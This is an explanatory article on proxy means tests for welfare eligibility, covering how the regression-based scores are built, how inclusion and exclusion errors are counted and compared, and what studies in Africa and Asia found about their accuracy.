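# Proxy means tests and the auditing of machine-learned welfare eligibility scores

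## What is a proxy means test?

A proxy means test is a formula for deciding which households are poor enough to receive aid. It predicts a household's consumption, the value of everything the household uses, from traits that an interviewer can see or check in a short visit, such as how many people live there, what the roof is made of, how long the head of the household stayed in school, and whether there is a fridge. Households whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff receive the aid, which may be a cash transfer, a health insurance subsidy or a school grant. In an ordinary means test, an official checks an applicant's income and assets. The proxy version uses these traits as substitutes for income that officials cannot reliably check.

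Governments in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, according to a 2018 count by Barrientos cited in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) lists three well-known examples: Colombia's Sisbén registry, Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme and Mexico's Progresa, later renamed Oportunidades. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) draws on a World Bank database that records the selection method of 1,985 social assistance and subsidy programmes. About 40% of the social assistance programmes select individual households, and 31% of those use a proxy means test, or roughly one social assistance programme in eight. Ordinary means tests are twice as common. Many of the remaining programmes go to a whole category of people, such as children or the elderly.

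The World Bank has promoted proxy means tests for decades, but the method has persistent opponents. The Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024) argues that poverty-targeted programmes have high error rates and have set back universal social protection by years.

### Why governments predict instead of measuring

Tax and payroll records make an ordinary means test workable in rich countries. Where most people farm or work informally, such records cover few of them, as Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle point out in *Reaching Poor People* (2017). In *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs* (1995), the World Bank economists Grosh and Baker described how some governments tested incomes anyway. In Belize, hospital clerks were told to set fees by patients' reported earnings. They put nearly every patient into one category, for incomes so low that few households with even one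 worker belonged in it, and nobody had raised the income bands since 1967. Sri Lanka's food stamp programme took reported incomes as given. In Jamaica, a social worker visited the home to look for gross mismatches with the reported income, but used no form or system of weights. The Jamaican and Sri Lankan schemes still delivered 56% and 57% of their benefits to the poorest 40% of people, compared with the 40% that handing out the stamps at random would have delivered.

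Income is an unreliable measure of living standards, partly because applicants gain by understating it. It also varies with the seasons and usually leaves out the crops a family grows and eats and the value of living in a house it owns. Grosh and Baker therefore treated consumption as the true standard of living, on the grounds that people have less reason to hide what they spend and that spending varies less over time.

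Kshirsagar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments*, estimate that measuring consumption takes several hours of an interviewer's time per household. A statistics office can do that for a few thousand households but not for every applicant to a national programme. Applicants' answers would also be suspect, because candidates for a benefit have strong incentives to under-report, as Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) note in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. A proxy means test avoids both problems by measuring living standards carefully in a small sample, where the answers don't affect anyone's benefits, and predicting them for everyone else.

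### Chile's form and the 1995 simulations

Chile had used something close to this since 1980. Its social workers carried a form, the Ficha CAS, with fourteen items on housing, location, schooling and work. Each answer earned points. A household that cooked with gas or electricity got 4, one that used coal or paraffin got 2, and one that burned wood got 0. The social worker added up the points and could tell the family on the spot whether it qualified. The weights came from a nutrition survey rather than consumption data. Officials built a general socio-economic index from the survey, then looked for a short list of easy questions that would reproduce it. The formula was public, and Grosh and Baker report that applicants could work out which answers to bribe a social worker to change. In 1987 Chile brought in a longer form, moved the scoring to computers and stopped publishing the exact weights.

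Grosh and Baker set out a way to estimate, before a programme starts, how many mistakes such a formula would make. They built on work by Glewwe and Kanaan, who in 1989 had used regression to predict living standards in Côte d'Ivoire. The method relies on a detailed household survey that records both a family's traits and its consumption. An analyst predicts consumption from the traits, decides who would have received aid, and then checks those decisions against the recorded consumption to see who would have been wrongly given or denied aid. Grosh and Baker did this with surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru.

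### From survey to list of recipients

Building a proxy means test starts with a reference survey, a sample survey that measures consumption directly and records the traits that might predict it. For Jamaica, this was a national survey of about 4,000 households from November 1989.

Next comes a regression, a calculation that finds the weight for each trait that best reproduces the consumption of the surveyed households. Analysts commonly work with the logarithm of consumption per person:

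log(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Each x is a trait, each b is the weight on that trait, a is a starting value, and e is the part the traits don't explain. Ordinary least squares, the standard technique, finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared e's over the whole survey. Taking logarithms turns the weights into percentage differences and keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit.

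The weights have no causal meaning. Owning a fridge can predict higher consumption without causing it, and Grosh and Baker accepted this because they wanted to identify the poor, not explain why they were poor. They were less comfortable that least squares penalises a wrong prediction about a rich household as heavily as one about a poor household, although only errors that move a household across the cutoff change who gets aid. They conceded that a method designed to minimise poverty directly would be better in theory, but kept least squares because it handles many variables at once and policymakers know it.

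Adding traits to the formula can make it more accurate, but it can also give families more chances to misreport. Grosh and Baker added traits to the Jamaican formula in stages. Location alone explained 11% of the variation in consumption. Adding housing quality raised the figure to 21%, family characteristics such as size and schooling raised it to 36%, and ownership of durable goods raised it to 41%, which still left more than half of the variation unexplained. The later additions are harder to verify. A social worker can see the walls and the toilet, but has to take the family's word about schooling, and the family can hide a radio before the visit.

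Some countries fit separate formulas for separate regions, because owning an air conditioner may indicate that a household is well off in a hot district but mean little in a mild one. Indonesia used the most formulas, about 500, with one for each district, according to Grosh and colleagues.

The agency then applies the weights to households outside the survey. It takes their traits from a social registry, a database that officials fill by registering whole districts at a time or by letting people come forward. Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi (2025), in *Global Insights on Social Registries*, found registries in 62 of the 131 countries they surveyed, with data on more than 1.1 billion people. Not every country with a registry uses a proxy means test. Chile, where the method began, now ranks households mainly on incomes drawn from tax, wage and pension records, with self-reported figures for informal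 work. Where a proxy means test is used, the registry records traits such as a household's roof and whether it has a fridge, but not its measured consumption, so checking how often the formula is wrong requires going back to a survey.

The cutoff can be a poverty line or a quota. Under a poverty-line rule, the programme takes every household whose predicted consumption falls below a fixed line. Under a quota rule, it takes a fixed share of households, starting from the lowest score. Grosh and Baker used a line of J$2,875, below which 30% of Jamaicans lived. Their location-only formula selected nobody, because predicted consumption in every area was above the line. The full formula selected 26.9% of people. A quota rule avoids this problem because it always fills its places, but it still selects the wrong households if the formula ranks them badly.

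The final result is a list of recipients, who sometimes have to meet further conditions as well. To receive Chile's Family Subsidy, a household needed a low enough score, up-to-date health care for its children under five and school enrolment for those over six. The municipality sent the names of eligible households to the institution that made the payments.

### A worked score

For example, an invented formula with three traits might start each household's score at 8.0, subtract 0.15 for each member, add 0.25 if the head finished secondary school, and add 0.30 if the household has a fridge. Households that score below 7.7 qualify.

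A household of five with no fridge, whose head finished secondary school, scores 8.0 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 7.5 and qualifies. The same household with a fridge scores 7.8 and does not. The score is the logarithm of predicted consumption per person, so 7.5 corresponds to about 1,810 currency units, the cutoff to about 2,210, and 7.8 to about 2,440. The fridge raises predicted consumption by 35%, and each extra member lowers it by about 14%. With a sixth member, the household with the fridge would score 7.65 and qualify.

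This sum doesn't include what the family eats or spends. If the family got its fridge before the main earner lost a job, it still scores 7.8 and gets no transfer, however little it now lives on. A successful trader with a secondary education, five dependants and no fridge scores 7.35 and gets the transfer.

### Counting the mistakes

The family with the old fridge and the trader are examples of the two ways a test can go wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 households are poor, meaning that a survey of their consumption puts them below the poverty line. The test selects 200 households, and 130 of those are poor.

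| | Truly poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Not selected | 170 | 630 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of truly poor households that the test leaves out:

exclusion error = poor households not selected ÷ all poor households = 170 ÷ 300 = 57%

Inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not truly poor:

inclusion error = selected households that are not poor ÷ all selected households = 70 ÷ 200 = 35%

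Coverage, the share of all households that the programme selects, is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. Adding or averaging the two error rates makes little sense because they have different denominators. Some authors divide by other totals and get quite different rates from the same table.

Grosh and Baker called these errors "undercoverage" and "leakage", and counted people where the table above counts households. Their full Jamaican formula had an exclusion error of 41.0% and an inclusion error of 34.2%. They found the first figure disappointingly high, but they still thought the method worthwhile because of two other results. First, half of the people whom the formula wrongly left out were in the tenth of the population just under the poverty line, and only 17% were in the poorest tenth. Second, they simulated the effect of a fixed budget of J$1 million on an index that gives most weight to the deepest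 poverty. The index fell by 12% when the money was divided equally among everyone, and by 44% when it was divided among those whom the formula selected. On African data, however, Brown and colleagues found that a common form of the test reduced poverty only slightly more, on average, than giving everyone the same payment.

Inclusion error costs the programme money, while exclusion error harms the people whom the test wrongly leaves out. Grosh and Baker point out that exclusion error costs the programme nothing, because these people receive no payments. A ministry that monitors only its spending could run a test with a very high exclusion error for years without noticing.

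### Frozen formulas and learned classifiers

A regression-based proxy means test is already a simple learned model. An algorithm finds the weights that best fit a set of examples, here surveyed households with measured consumption, and applies those weights to households whose consumption is unknown. Newer techniques work the same way but place fewer restrictions on the form of the rule. Carrillo and colleagues began with linear regressions and single decision trees and ended with gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. This was their most accurate model by a substantial margin, but no social worker could read it as a list of points, and they had to build separate software to explain individual scores.

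A score built with machine learning can still be static. Kshirsagar and colleagues used machine learning on Zambia's 2015 living conditions survey to pick the ten most useful questions and set their weights, then rounded the weights to whole numbers for a scorecard. A thatched roof scores 0 points, iron sheets 7, and cement or asbestos 10. The interviewer adds up the points by hand and looks up the probability of poverty in a table. Kshirsagar and colleagues recommend updating such scorecards as conditions change and new surveys appear. Until someone updates it, the Zambian scorecard is as fixed as Chile's 1980 form, which stayed in use for seven years.

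With most proxy means tests, the agency fits the formula once and leaves it unchanged for years, because new weights require a new reference survey and a decision to change the existing list of recipients.

For auditing purposes, a learned classifier is an eligibility score whose rule an algorithm fits to data and whose operators may refit it after launch. Retraining means refitting the score on newer data and putting the new version into use. Somebody has to do this, using new households with known consumption or some substitute for it, although Grosh and colleagues describe machine learning systems as adapting when new data arrive, which sounds automatic. If a new survey cut the weight on the fridge in the invented formula from 0.30 to 0.15, the household of five that scored 7.8 would score 7.65 and qualify, even though its circumstances hadn't changed.

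An auditor who checks a frozen formula against a survey can be sure that the same weights will still be in use next year, even if the country has changed. But the operator of a learned classifier may replace the audited version before the auditor publishes the findings.

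## Why do reported error rates differ so much?

Two auditors can check the same formula against the same survey and publish very different error rates without either making a mistake. They may divide by different totals, assume different numbers of recipients, test on different households or measure consumption differently.

### Denominators

In the example of 1,000 households, the 70 wrongly selected ones gave an inclusion error of 35%. They are also 7% of all households and 10% of the 700 non-poor households. Machine-learning researchers call the 10% figure the false positive rate, and an auditor trained in that field may report it instead of the inclusion error. The 170 poor households that the test left out are 57% of the poor but 17% of all households.

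Published studies don't always make clear which total they divided by. In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024) built formulas from surveys in Malawi and Tanzania and wrote that the Malawian one missed around 7% of poor households. The counts in the 2023 working paper of the same name show that 7% is a share of all households. The formula was tested on 2,255 households, of which 1,436 were poor, and it missed 157 of the poor ones, so the exclusion error was 11%. The same correction raises the Tanzanian figure from 11% to 25%.

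Accuracy, the share of all households that a test classifies correctly, can also make a formula look better than it is. The test in the example classifies 760 of the 1,000 households correctly, or 76%, but a test that selected nobody would still be correct for 70% of them.

Inconsistent terminology also makes error rates harder to compare. Some economists borrow "Type 1" and "Type 2" error from statistics. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, use Type 1 for selecting people who are not poor, and point out that Grosh and Baker used the labels the other way round.

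A reader who knows the coverage and the poverty rate can at least work out one error from the other, because

coverage × (1 − inclusion error) = poverty rate × (1 − exclusion error)

Both sides equal the share of all households that are poor and selected. In the example, 20% × 65% and 30% × 43% both come to 13%.

### Quotas, poverty lines and lotteries

Suppose the programme now has money for 300 households and uses a quota rule, and that 180 of the 300 it selects are poor. The other 120 are not, so the inclusion error is 120 ÷ 300, or 40%. The programme has also left out 120 of the 300 poor households, so the exclusion error is 40% too. When the number of places equals the number of poor households, the two errors are always equal, and an auditor who reports both gives no more information than one who reports either. This is because every poor household that the formula misses leaves a place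 for one that is not poor.

Whether 40% is good depends on what a programme could achieve with no information. If it drew 300 households by lottery, about 90 would be poor, and both errors would be 70%. The formula makes 43% fewer mistakes than the lottery. In general, a lottery's inclusion error equals the share of the population that is not poor, and its exclusion error equals the share of households it doesn't select.

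The baseline is different for the original test, which had 200 places. A lottery would leave out 80% of the poor, and even a perfect formula would leave out 33%, because there are 300 poor households. The test's exclusion error of 57% is halfway between the two.

Even measures that use a lottery as the baseline can rank tests differently. Brown and colleagues use the targeting differential, which is coverage among the poor minus coverage among the non-poor, so a lottery scores zero. The test with 200 places scores 33 points (43% − 10%) and the one with 300 places scores 43 points (60% − 17%), so the second ranks higher. Another measure is how far a test gets from a lottery towards a perfect list of the same length. The first test ranks higher on this measure, with 50% against 43%.

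Brown and colleagues also show that the same scores can produce very different error rates depending on whether eligibility is set by a quota or a poverty line. They fitted formulas to surveys from nine African countries and applied both rules. With the line set so that 20% of people were poor, the poverty-line rule gave an average inclusion error of 48% and an average exclusion error of 81%, while the quota rule gave 51% for both. With 40% of people poor, the choice mattered much less. The poverty-line rule gave an inclusion error of 31% and an exclusion error of 36%, and the quota rule gave 32% for both.

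The large gap at the lower line arises because a regression's predictions vary less than actual consumption. Least squares roughly assigns each household the average consumption of households with the same traits, so few households get a very low prediction. In the nine countries, the formulas explained 53% of the variation in consumption on average. If the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, the predictions have √0.53, or 73%, of the true spread, and only about 12% of people have predictions below the line that 20% are actually below. Brown and colleagues found that 8% did on average. For the higher line, which is nearer the middle of the distribution, they found 37% instead of 40%.

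Comparing each quota result with a lottery also narrows the gap between them. At the lower line, the formulas had an error of 51% where a lottery would have had 80%, so they removed 36% of the lottery's errors. At the higher line, they had an error of 32% where a lottery would have had 60%, so they removed 47%. The formulas were worse at finding the poorest fifth, but by less than the difference in raw error rates.

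### Coverage

A programme can cut its exclusion error without improving its formula at all, by selecting more households. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give an equation for how far this goes. It assumes that true and predicted living standards both follow bell curves, and it uses R², the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains:

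share of the poor selected = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(c), Φ⁻¹(p); √R²) ÷ p

Here c is coverage and p is the poverty rate. Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a position on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the chance that a household falls below both positions, given a correlation of √R² between prediction and truth. If R² is zero, the share of the poor selected is simply c, as in a lottery. With a poverty rate of 30% and an R² of 0.5, the equation gives these results:

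| Coverage | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | False positive rate | Exclusion error of a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 17% | 2% | 90% |
| 20% | 52% | 28% | 8% | 80% |
| 30% | 36% | 36% | 15% | 70% |
| 40% | 24% | 43% | 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 15% | 49% | 35% | 50% |

Every row uses the same formula and the same households. If a ministry doubled its programme from 20% to 40% of households, it could report that its exclusion error had fallen by more than half, and an opponent could reply that its inclusion error had risen by half.

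Some studies shrink the target group along with the programme, so that a programme for 10% of households is judged on whether it finds the poorest 10%. In these studies, inclusion and exclusion errors both rise as coverage falls. *Targeting the Poorest*, published by Australia's foreign ministry, reports errors of 44% to 55% when formulas in four Asian and African countries select 20% of the population, and higher errors at lower coverage. Errors from random selection also rise, from 80% at 20% coverage to 90% at 10%.

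Widening coverage often reaches more of the poor than improving the formula. In the table's middle row, raising coverage by ten points cuts the exclusion error from 36% to 24%, while raising R² by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.6, cuts it only to 31%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that small increases in coverage generally help more than equal increases in R², unless R² is very low or very high, or the programme already selects more people than it is trying to find. They leave policymakers to work out what each improvement would cost, and they treat selecting someone who isn't badly off as harmless. Treating it as harmless is reasonable for an interview at a job centre but less so for a cash transfer, where every extra recipient costs money.

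### R², rank correlation and ROC curves

Many studies summarise a formula with a single statistic that doesn't depend on a cutoff, most commonly R². R² measures fit across the whole range of consumption, so a trait that separates comfortable households from rich ones can raise it without changing who receives aid. It is also a poor guide to exclusion unless the reader knows the coverage. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model to predict how long German jobseekers would stay out of work, and its R² was only 0.15. Yet the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells included 56% of those who stayed unemployed for more than a year. That is a larger share of the target group than the much better formula in the table identifies at 20% coverage.

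Rank correlation compares the formula's ranking of households with their ranking in the survey. It suits a quota programme better than R² does, because a quota depends only on the ranking. But a formula can rank most of the population well and still mix up the households around the cutoff. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) criticises a study of Malawian villages for reporting a rank correlation of 0.75 without reporting inclusion or exclusion errors.

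A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of the poor that a test selects against the share of the non-poor that it selects, at every cutoff. The rows of the table are points on one such curve, running from 28% of the poor and 2% of the non-poor up to 85% and 35%. Analysts often report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poor household has a lower score than a randomly chosen non-poor one. The area is 0.5 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect formula. It gives some weight to cutoffs that no ministry could afford, and it doesn't depend on how common poverty is, although the inclusion error does. The original test selects 43% of the poor and 10% of the non-poor. If only 100 of the 1,000 households were poor, a test at the same point on the curve would select 43 poor households and 90 others, and the inclusion error would rise from 35% to 68%.

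Rank correlation and ROC curves don't show whether predictions are all too high or all too low. If a formula overstated every household's consumption by 20%, both would stay the same. A quota programme would still select the same households, but a programme that used a poverty line would turn away many poor families.

### Testing on the households that set the weights

The weights that best fit the surveyed households also fit that sample's peculiarities. An auditor who tests the formula on the same households, an in-sample test, will therefore overestimate its accuracy. Even if k traits are unrelated to consumption, regressing consumption on them across n households will give an average R² of about k ÷ (n − 1). Fifty such traits would seem to explain about 10% of the variation among 500 households, and about 1% among 4,000. The risk is greatest with small surveys, long lists of traits, and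 flexible machine-learning models, which can fit far more of a sample's peculiarities than a weighted sum can.

An out-of-sample test avoids this by counting errors only on households that were not used to fit the formula. Dietrich and colleagues fitted their formulas on 80% of each survey and counted errors on the other 20%. They chose between versions of a model by cross-validation, which splits the fitting sample into ten parts, fits on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been tested. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray had about 1.5 million Indonesian survey records, so they could fit on 20% and test on 80%.

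Programmes themselves rarely seem to run out-of-sample tests. In 2021 Dietrich and colleagues searched the public documents of eleven East African cash transfer programmes that use proxy means tests, and found no out-of-sample test for any of them. Some ministries may have run one without publishing it.

Testing a score on held-out households cannot reveal an error that affects the whole survey, because those households answered the same questionnaire in the same year.

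### Errors in the "true" figure

Auditors calculate all of these error rates as if the survey's consumption figures were correct. But a family interviewed in a week when it bought little will look poorer than it is. If the formula correctly leaves that family out, the auditor will record an exclusion error. Random mistakes like this make a formula look less accurate than it is. In five countries where surveys had visited the same households more than once, Brown and colleagues tried to reduce these mistakes by averaging each household's consumption across visits. Most of the error measures improved, more clearly for inclusion than for exclusion, but the study's main conclusions did not change. Averaging also smooths out real changes in living standards, so better measurement may not explain all of the improvement.

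Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more damage, because the regression reproduces them in its predictions. An experiment in Tanzania in 2007 and 2008 randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight consumption questionnaires. Some asked people to recall their consumption over a period of between a week and a year, and others had them keep a diary for two weeks. In the most careful version, each person kept a diary and interviewers visited often. Recall produced lower consumption figures than these personal diaries, and the gap was larger for poorer households and for those with more adults, according to the experimenters' summary, quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog.

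*Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?* (Gazeaud 2020) used this experiment to compare formulas fitted on the best data with formulas fitted on data from the weaker questionnaires. The weaker data distorted the weights and reduced the formulas' predictive performance by 5% to 27%. With an absolute poverty line of $1.25 a day, targeting errors became 10% to 34% more common, which would raise an error rate of 40% to between 44% and 54%. With a relative threshold, which counts the lowest 30% as poor, the effects on targeting were small and not statistically significant. Gazeaud concludes that survey errors shift the level of the predictions much more than the ranking of households. However, the experiment had only about 500 households per questionnaire, so it could have missed a modest effect on the ranking.

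The diaries are not a perfect standard either. In *Measurement errors in recall food consumption data*, Ahmed, Brzozowski and Crossley studied households that had reported their food consumption both from recall and in diaries. They found substantial errors in the recall data and some evidence of errors in the diaries.

Analysts also have to decide how to compare households of different sizes. Dividing consumption by the square root of the number of members, rather than the number itself, accounts for the savings from sharing a house and a stove. This makes large families look better off relative to small ones, so some households change from poor to non-poor. Some of the formula's errors then become correct decisions, even though the scores haven't changed.

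### Weighting errors by how poor the household is

An exclusion error of 57% could mean that a formula missed the 170 households closest to the poverty line or the 170 poorest. Dietrich and colleagues address this by giving each household a weight:

weight = (poverty line ÷ household's consumption per person)^ρ

The exponent ρ (rho) represents how strongly a society dislikes inequality. If ρ is zero, every household has a weight of 1 and it makes no difference who gets the money. If ρ is 0.7, a transfer to a household living on half the poverty line counts 1.62 times as much as one to a household at the line, and a transfer to a household living on twice the line counts 0.62 times as much. (The published equation has the fraction upside down, which would favour the rich and contradicts the accompanying text.)

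They then simulated a programme with a fixed budget, enough to give one unit of money to every household that was actually poor. The programme divides this budget equally among the households that the formula classes as poor. The welfare loss is the percentage by which the weighted value of these transfers falls short of what perfect selection would achieve. A formula that classes too many households as poor therefore causes a welfare loss even if it misses no poor household, because each recipient gets less.

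This can change which formula looks best. In Malawi, gradient boosting predicted consumption better than linear regression (an R² of 0.62 against 0.58) and classified slightly more households correctly, but its welfare loss was larger. Dietrich and colleagues traced most of the difference to the size of the transfers. That source of difference disappeared when they gave the money to a fixed share of households instead. The result points to a problem with poverty-line rules under fixed budgets more than it shows that better prediction harms the poor.

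Their first case study, in Tanzania, concerned biased labels. In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, in this case consumption. Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on the experiment's recall data and another on its diary data, and tested both on the same 300 households, using diary consumption as the truth:

| | Recall model | Diary model |
|---|---|---|
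| Share classed as poor (true share 39%) | 53% | 39% |
| Exclusion error | 21% | 36% |
| Inclusion error | 42% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 72% |

The recall model had the lower exclusion error, and the two models were almost equally accurate. But the recall model spread the budget over 159 households instead of 117, and its welfare loss was up to five percentage points higher. That difference made up nearly 30% of its total loss and fell mainly on smaller households. When Dietrich and colleagues used only the most closely supervised diaries, the share rose to almost half, though only 105 test households had kept such diaries. A programme that fits and checks its formula on recall data would not detect this part of the loss.

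The second case study was about unstable weights. The survey in Malawi ran for a full year, so Dietrich and colleagues could train one model on households interviewed in the lean season, when 69% were poor, and another on households interviewed around the harvest, when 61% were. They tested both on 1,125 harvest-season households. The lean-season model classed 76% of them as poor, though 60% were. It missed 6% of the poor, compared with 13% for the harvest model, but its transfers were about 15% smaller. With ρ at 0.7, its welfare loss was almost five points higher, a gap equal to about half of the loss.

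Both comparisons depend on a fixed budget. If a government paid each selected household a set amount, however many it selected, the models that classed more households as poor would have reached more of the poor with full transfers, at a higher cost. The Malawian comparison also depends on the season used for the test. Dietrich and colleagues used harvest-season households as the standard, and acknowledge that they had no definite reason to prefer them to lean-season households.

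## How large are the formula's errors?

When a proxy means test selects a fifth of the population, it usually misses about half of the poorest fifth. Researchers have found errors of roughly this size in more than a dozen African and Asian countries. Supporters and opponents of the method get similar figures, but disagree about whether such errors are acceptable and what governments should do instead.

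### Four countries at six levels of coverage

In *Targeting the Poorest* (2011), written for AusAID, Australia's aid agency at the time, Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde tested formulas for Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. Three of these countries already had a formula, and they built one for Rwanda in the same way. They applied each formula to a national household survey and checked, for example, whether a programme with places for 10% of the population would reach the poorest 10%. Because the programme and its target group are the same size, the inclusion and exclusion errors are equal.

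| Coverage | Error in the four countries | Error of a lottery | Share of the lottery's errors that the formulas removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64–75% | 95% | 21–33% |
| 10% | 57–71% | 90% | 21–37% |
| 15% | 52–61% | 85% | 28–39% |
| 20% | 44–55% | 80% | 31–45% |
| 30% | 35–43% | 70% | 39–50% |
| 40% | 27–38% | 60% | 37–55% |

Smaller groups are harder to hit by chance, but the formulas also improved less on chance when the group was small (last column). At 5% coverage they still found 25% to 36% of the poorest twentieth, compared with 5% for a lottery. Indonesia's formula, which had the lowest R² (0.37, against 0.44 to 0.57 elsewhere), had the highest error at 10%, 20% and 30% coverage.

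Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017) added simulations for Nepal, Pakistan and Uganda in *Exclusion by design*, a paper for the International Labour Organization. They put the typical error at about 60% when a programme covers 10% of the population and about 50% when it covers 20%. They note that these are in-sample tests, so the errors would be higher on new households.

An analyst's choices can change which households qualify while barely changing the overall error rate. Kidd and Wylde found this when they varied several choices that have no right answer, such as whether to count a child as one person or half a person when dividing up a household's consumption. Counting children as half a person changed the decision for about 16% of the target group in Bangladesh. In Indonesia, adding common traits such as fridges and jewellery to the formula changed it for 11% to 13%. Sri Lanka's survey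 had no recorded answer about land for many households, and the decision changed for up to 20% depending on whether the missing answers were treated as "no land" or those households were left out of the regression.

### Nine African countries

Brown and colleagues tested more versions of the formula, using surveys from 2009 to 2014 of 2,650 to 10,265 households per country. Their basic formula uses the toilet, the building materials, the cooking fuel, the size and make-up of the household, its religion and region, and the age, sex, schooling and occupation of its head. The table gives figures from their 2016 working paper, which became a journal article in 2018, and the errors shown are for a quota rule.

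| Country | R², everyone | R², poorest 40% only | Error in finding the poorest 20% | Error in finding the poorest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 0.26 | 39% | 24% |
| Ghana | 0.56 | 0.28 | 43% | 29% |
| Uganda | 0.50 | 0.21 | 46% | 34% |
| Tanzania | 0.59 | 0.16 | 51% | 31% |
| Burkina Faso | 0.64 | 0.11 | 52% | 33% |
| Malawi | 0.57 | 0.11 | 55% | 37% |
| Mali | 0.42 | 0.10 | 55% | 38% |
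| Niger | 0.63 | 0.11 | 58% | 36% |
| Ethiopia | 0.32 | 0.15 | 62% | 41% |

Burkina Faso and Niger have the highest R² in the first column, but their formulas made more errors than Uganda's in finding the poorest 20%. The second column, which comes from regressions that Brown and colleagues ran on the poorest 40% alone, is a better guide to these errors. The three countries with the highest values in that column had the fewest errors in finding the poorest 20%.

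Some of the drop between the two columns is automatic, because a narrow slice of the population has less variation to explain. If consumption followed a bell curve, restricting the sample to the poorest 40% would cut Nigeria's R² from 0.58 to about 0.30, close to the actual 0.26. The same calculation for Niger gives about 0.35, but the actual figure is 0.11. The traits in Niger's formula seem to be much better at separating richer households from the rest than at separating poor households from each other.

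Brown and colleagues found that many of the people the formulas wrongly selected lived fairly close to the poverty line.

### Why the formula overestimates the poorest

Brown and colleagues' formulas overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth of people by 50% to 100%. A household can be much poorer than its traits suggest, for reasons no formula takes into account. A ministry's form records whether a household has a fridge, but rarely how old it is or whether it works. In Zambia, residents told Kidd and colleagues that some people had taken broken fridges and televisions from rubbish tips to use as ornaments, and had lost points for owning them.

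Most households that share a very poor household's traits are better off than it is, so least squares, which predicts roughly their average, places it too high. If true and predicted consumption, both in logarithms, follow bell curves together, the size of the effect depends only on R²:

average prediction = mean + R² × (true consumption − mean)

The multiplier is R² because least squares makes the predictions uncorrelated with their errors. The covariance between predicted and true consumption therefore equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of true consumption.

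Kidd and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for a formula's R². A household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean is poorer than about 93% of the population, but a formula with an R² of 0.46 places such households only 0.69 standard deviations below the mean on average (0.46 × 1.5). If 20% of households fall below the poverty line, the line is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the average prediction for these very poor households is above it. If one standard deviation is 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, they consume about 41% of what a typical household does, and the formula puts them at 66%.

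Predictions for equally poor households vary, so some still qualify. The next table gives the chance of selection at different levels of poverty under the same formula.

| Household's true position | Average prediction (standard deviations below the mean) | Chance of selection, poverty-line rule | Chance of selection, 20% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly average | 0 | 5% | 13% |
| Poorer than 80% of households | 0.39 | 18% | 36% |
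| Poorer than 90% | 0.59 | 31% | 51% |
| Poorer than 93% | 0.69 | 38% | 59% |
| Poorer than 98% | 0.92 | 56% | 76% |

Under the poverty-line rule, the formula selects only about 11% of households, although 20% are poor. A quota corrects the number selected by raising the cutoff to 0.57 standard deviations below the mean. It does not change the ranking, and nearly half of the households in the tenth percentile are still not selected.

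The table assumes a formula that fits equally well everywhere, yet the overestimate still grows with distance below the mean. Kidd and colleagues attribute the larger errors at the bottom to least squares fitting the middle of the distribution best, which may add to the problem in real surveys. The table also shows that the poorest households have a better chance of selection than households just under the line. Programmes for the poorest 5% or 10% have high error rates because the formula can't reliably tell those households from the many others that are nearly as poor.

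A forecast for Pakistan shows how strong the effect can be among the poorest. In 2009 the World Bank predicted that a formula aimed at the poorest 10% would miss 88% of them. Kidd and Wylde worked out that this figure came from a rule that selected only people whose predicted consumption was below a poverty line. Actual consumption was below that line for 10% of people, but predicted consumption was below it for only 2.4%, so the simulated programme left three quarters of its places empty. If all the places had been filled, the formula would have missed about 67% of the poorest 10%.

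### More traits and different regressions

Brown and colleagues then tried to improve the formula by almost doubling the number of variables, adding the water source, electricity, crowding, a separate kitchen and a longer list of possessions. With a 20% quota, the average error fell from 51% to 46%. Adding recent shocks, food shortages or facts about the community reduced it very little further. When they cut the long formula to its strongest predictors, as a ministry might do to save interviewers' time, the errors rose back to about their original level. A separate formula for households with elderly or disabled members reduced the error for that group from 50% to 47%.

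Changing the regression method had a much larger effect under the poverty-line rule. Least squares predicts the average consumption of households with the same traits, while quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile. Brown and colleagues set that percentile at the poverty rate. If 20% of people are poor, their formula selects a household when at least 20% of households like it are poor, whereas an ordinary formula selects it only when about half are.

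The average exclusion error fell from 81% to 19%, while the inclusion error rose from 48% to 62%. These averages imply that the new formula, which used quantile regression, selected about 42% of people, compared with 8% for the old one, which used least squares. When Brown and colleagues fixed the share of people selected at 20%, both methods had an average error of 51%. Quantile regression's whole advantage came from selecting more people, which a ministry could also do by raising the cutoff on its existing formula.

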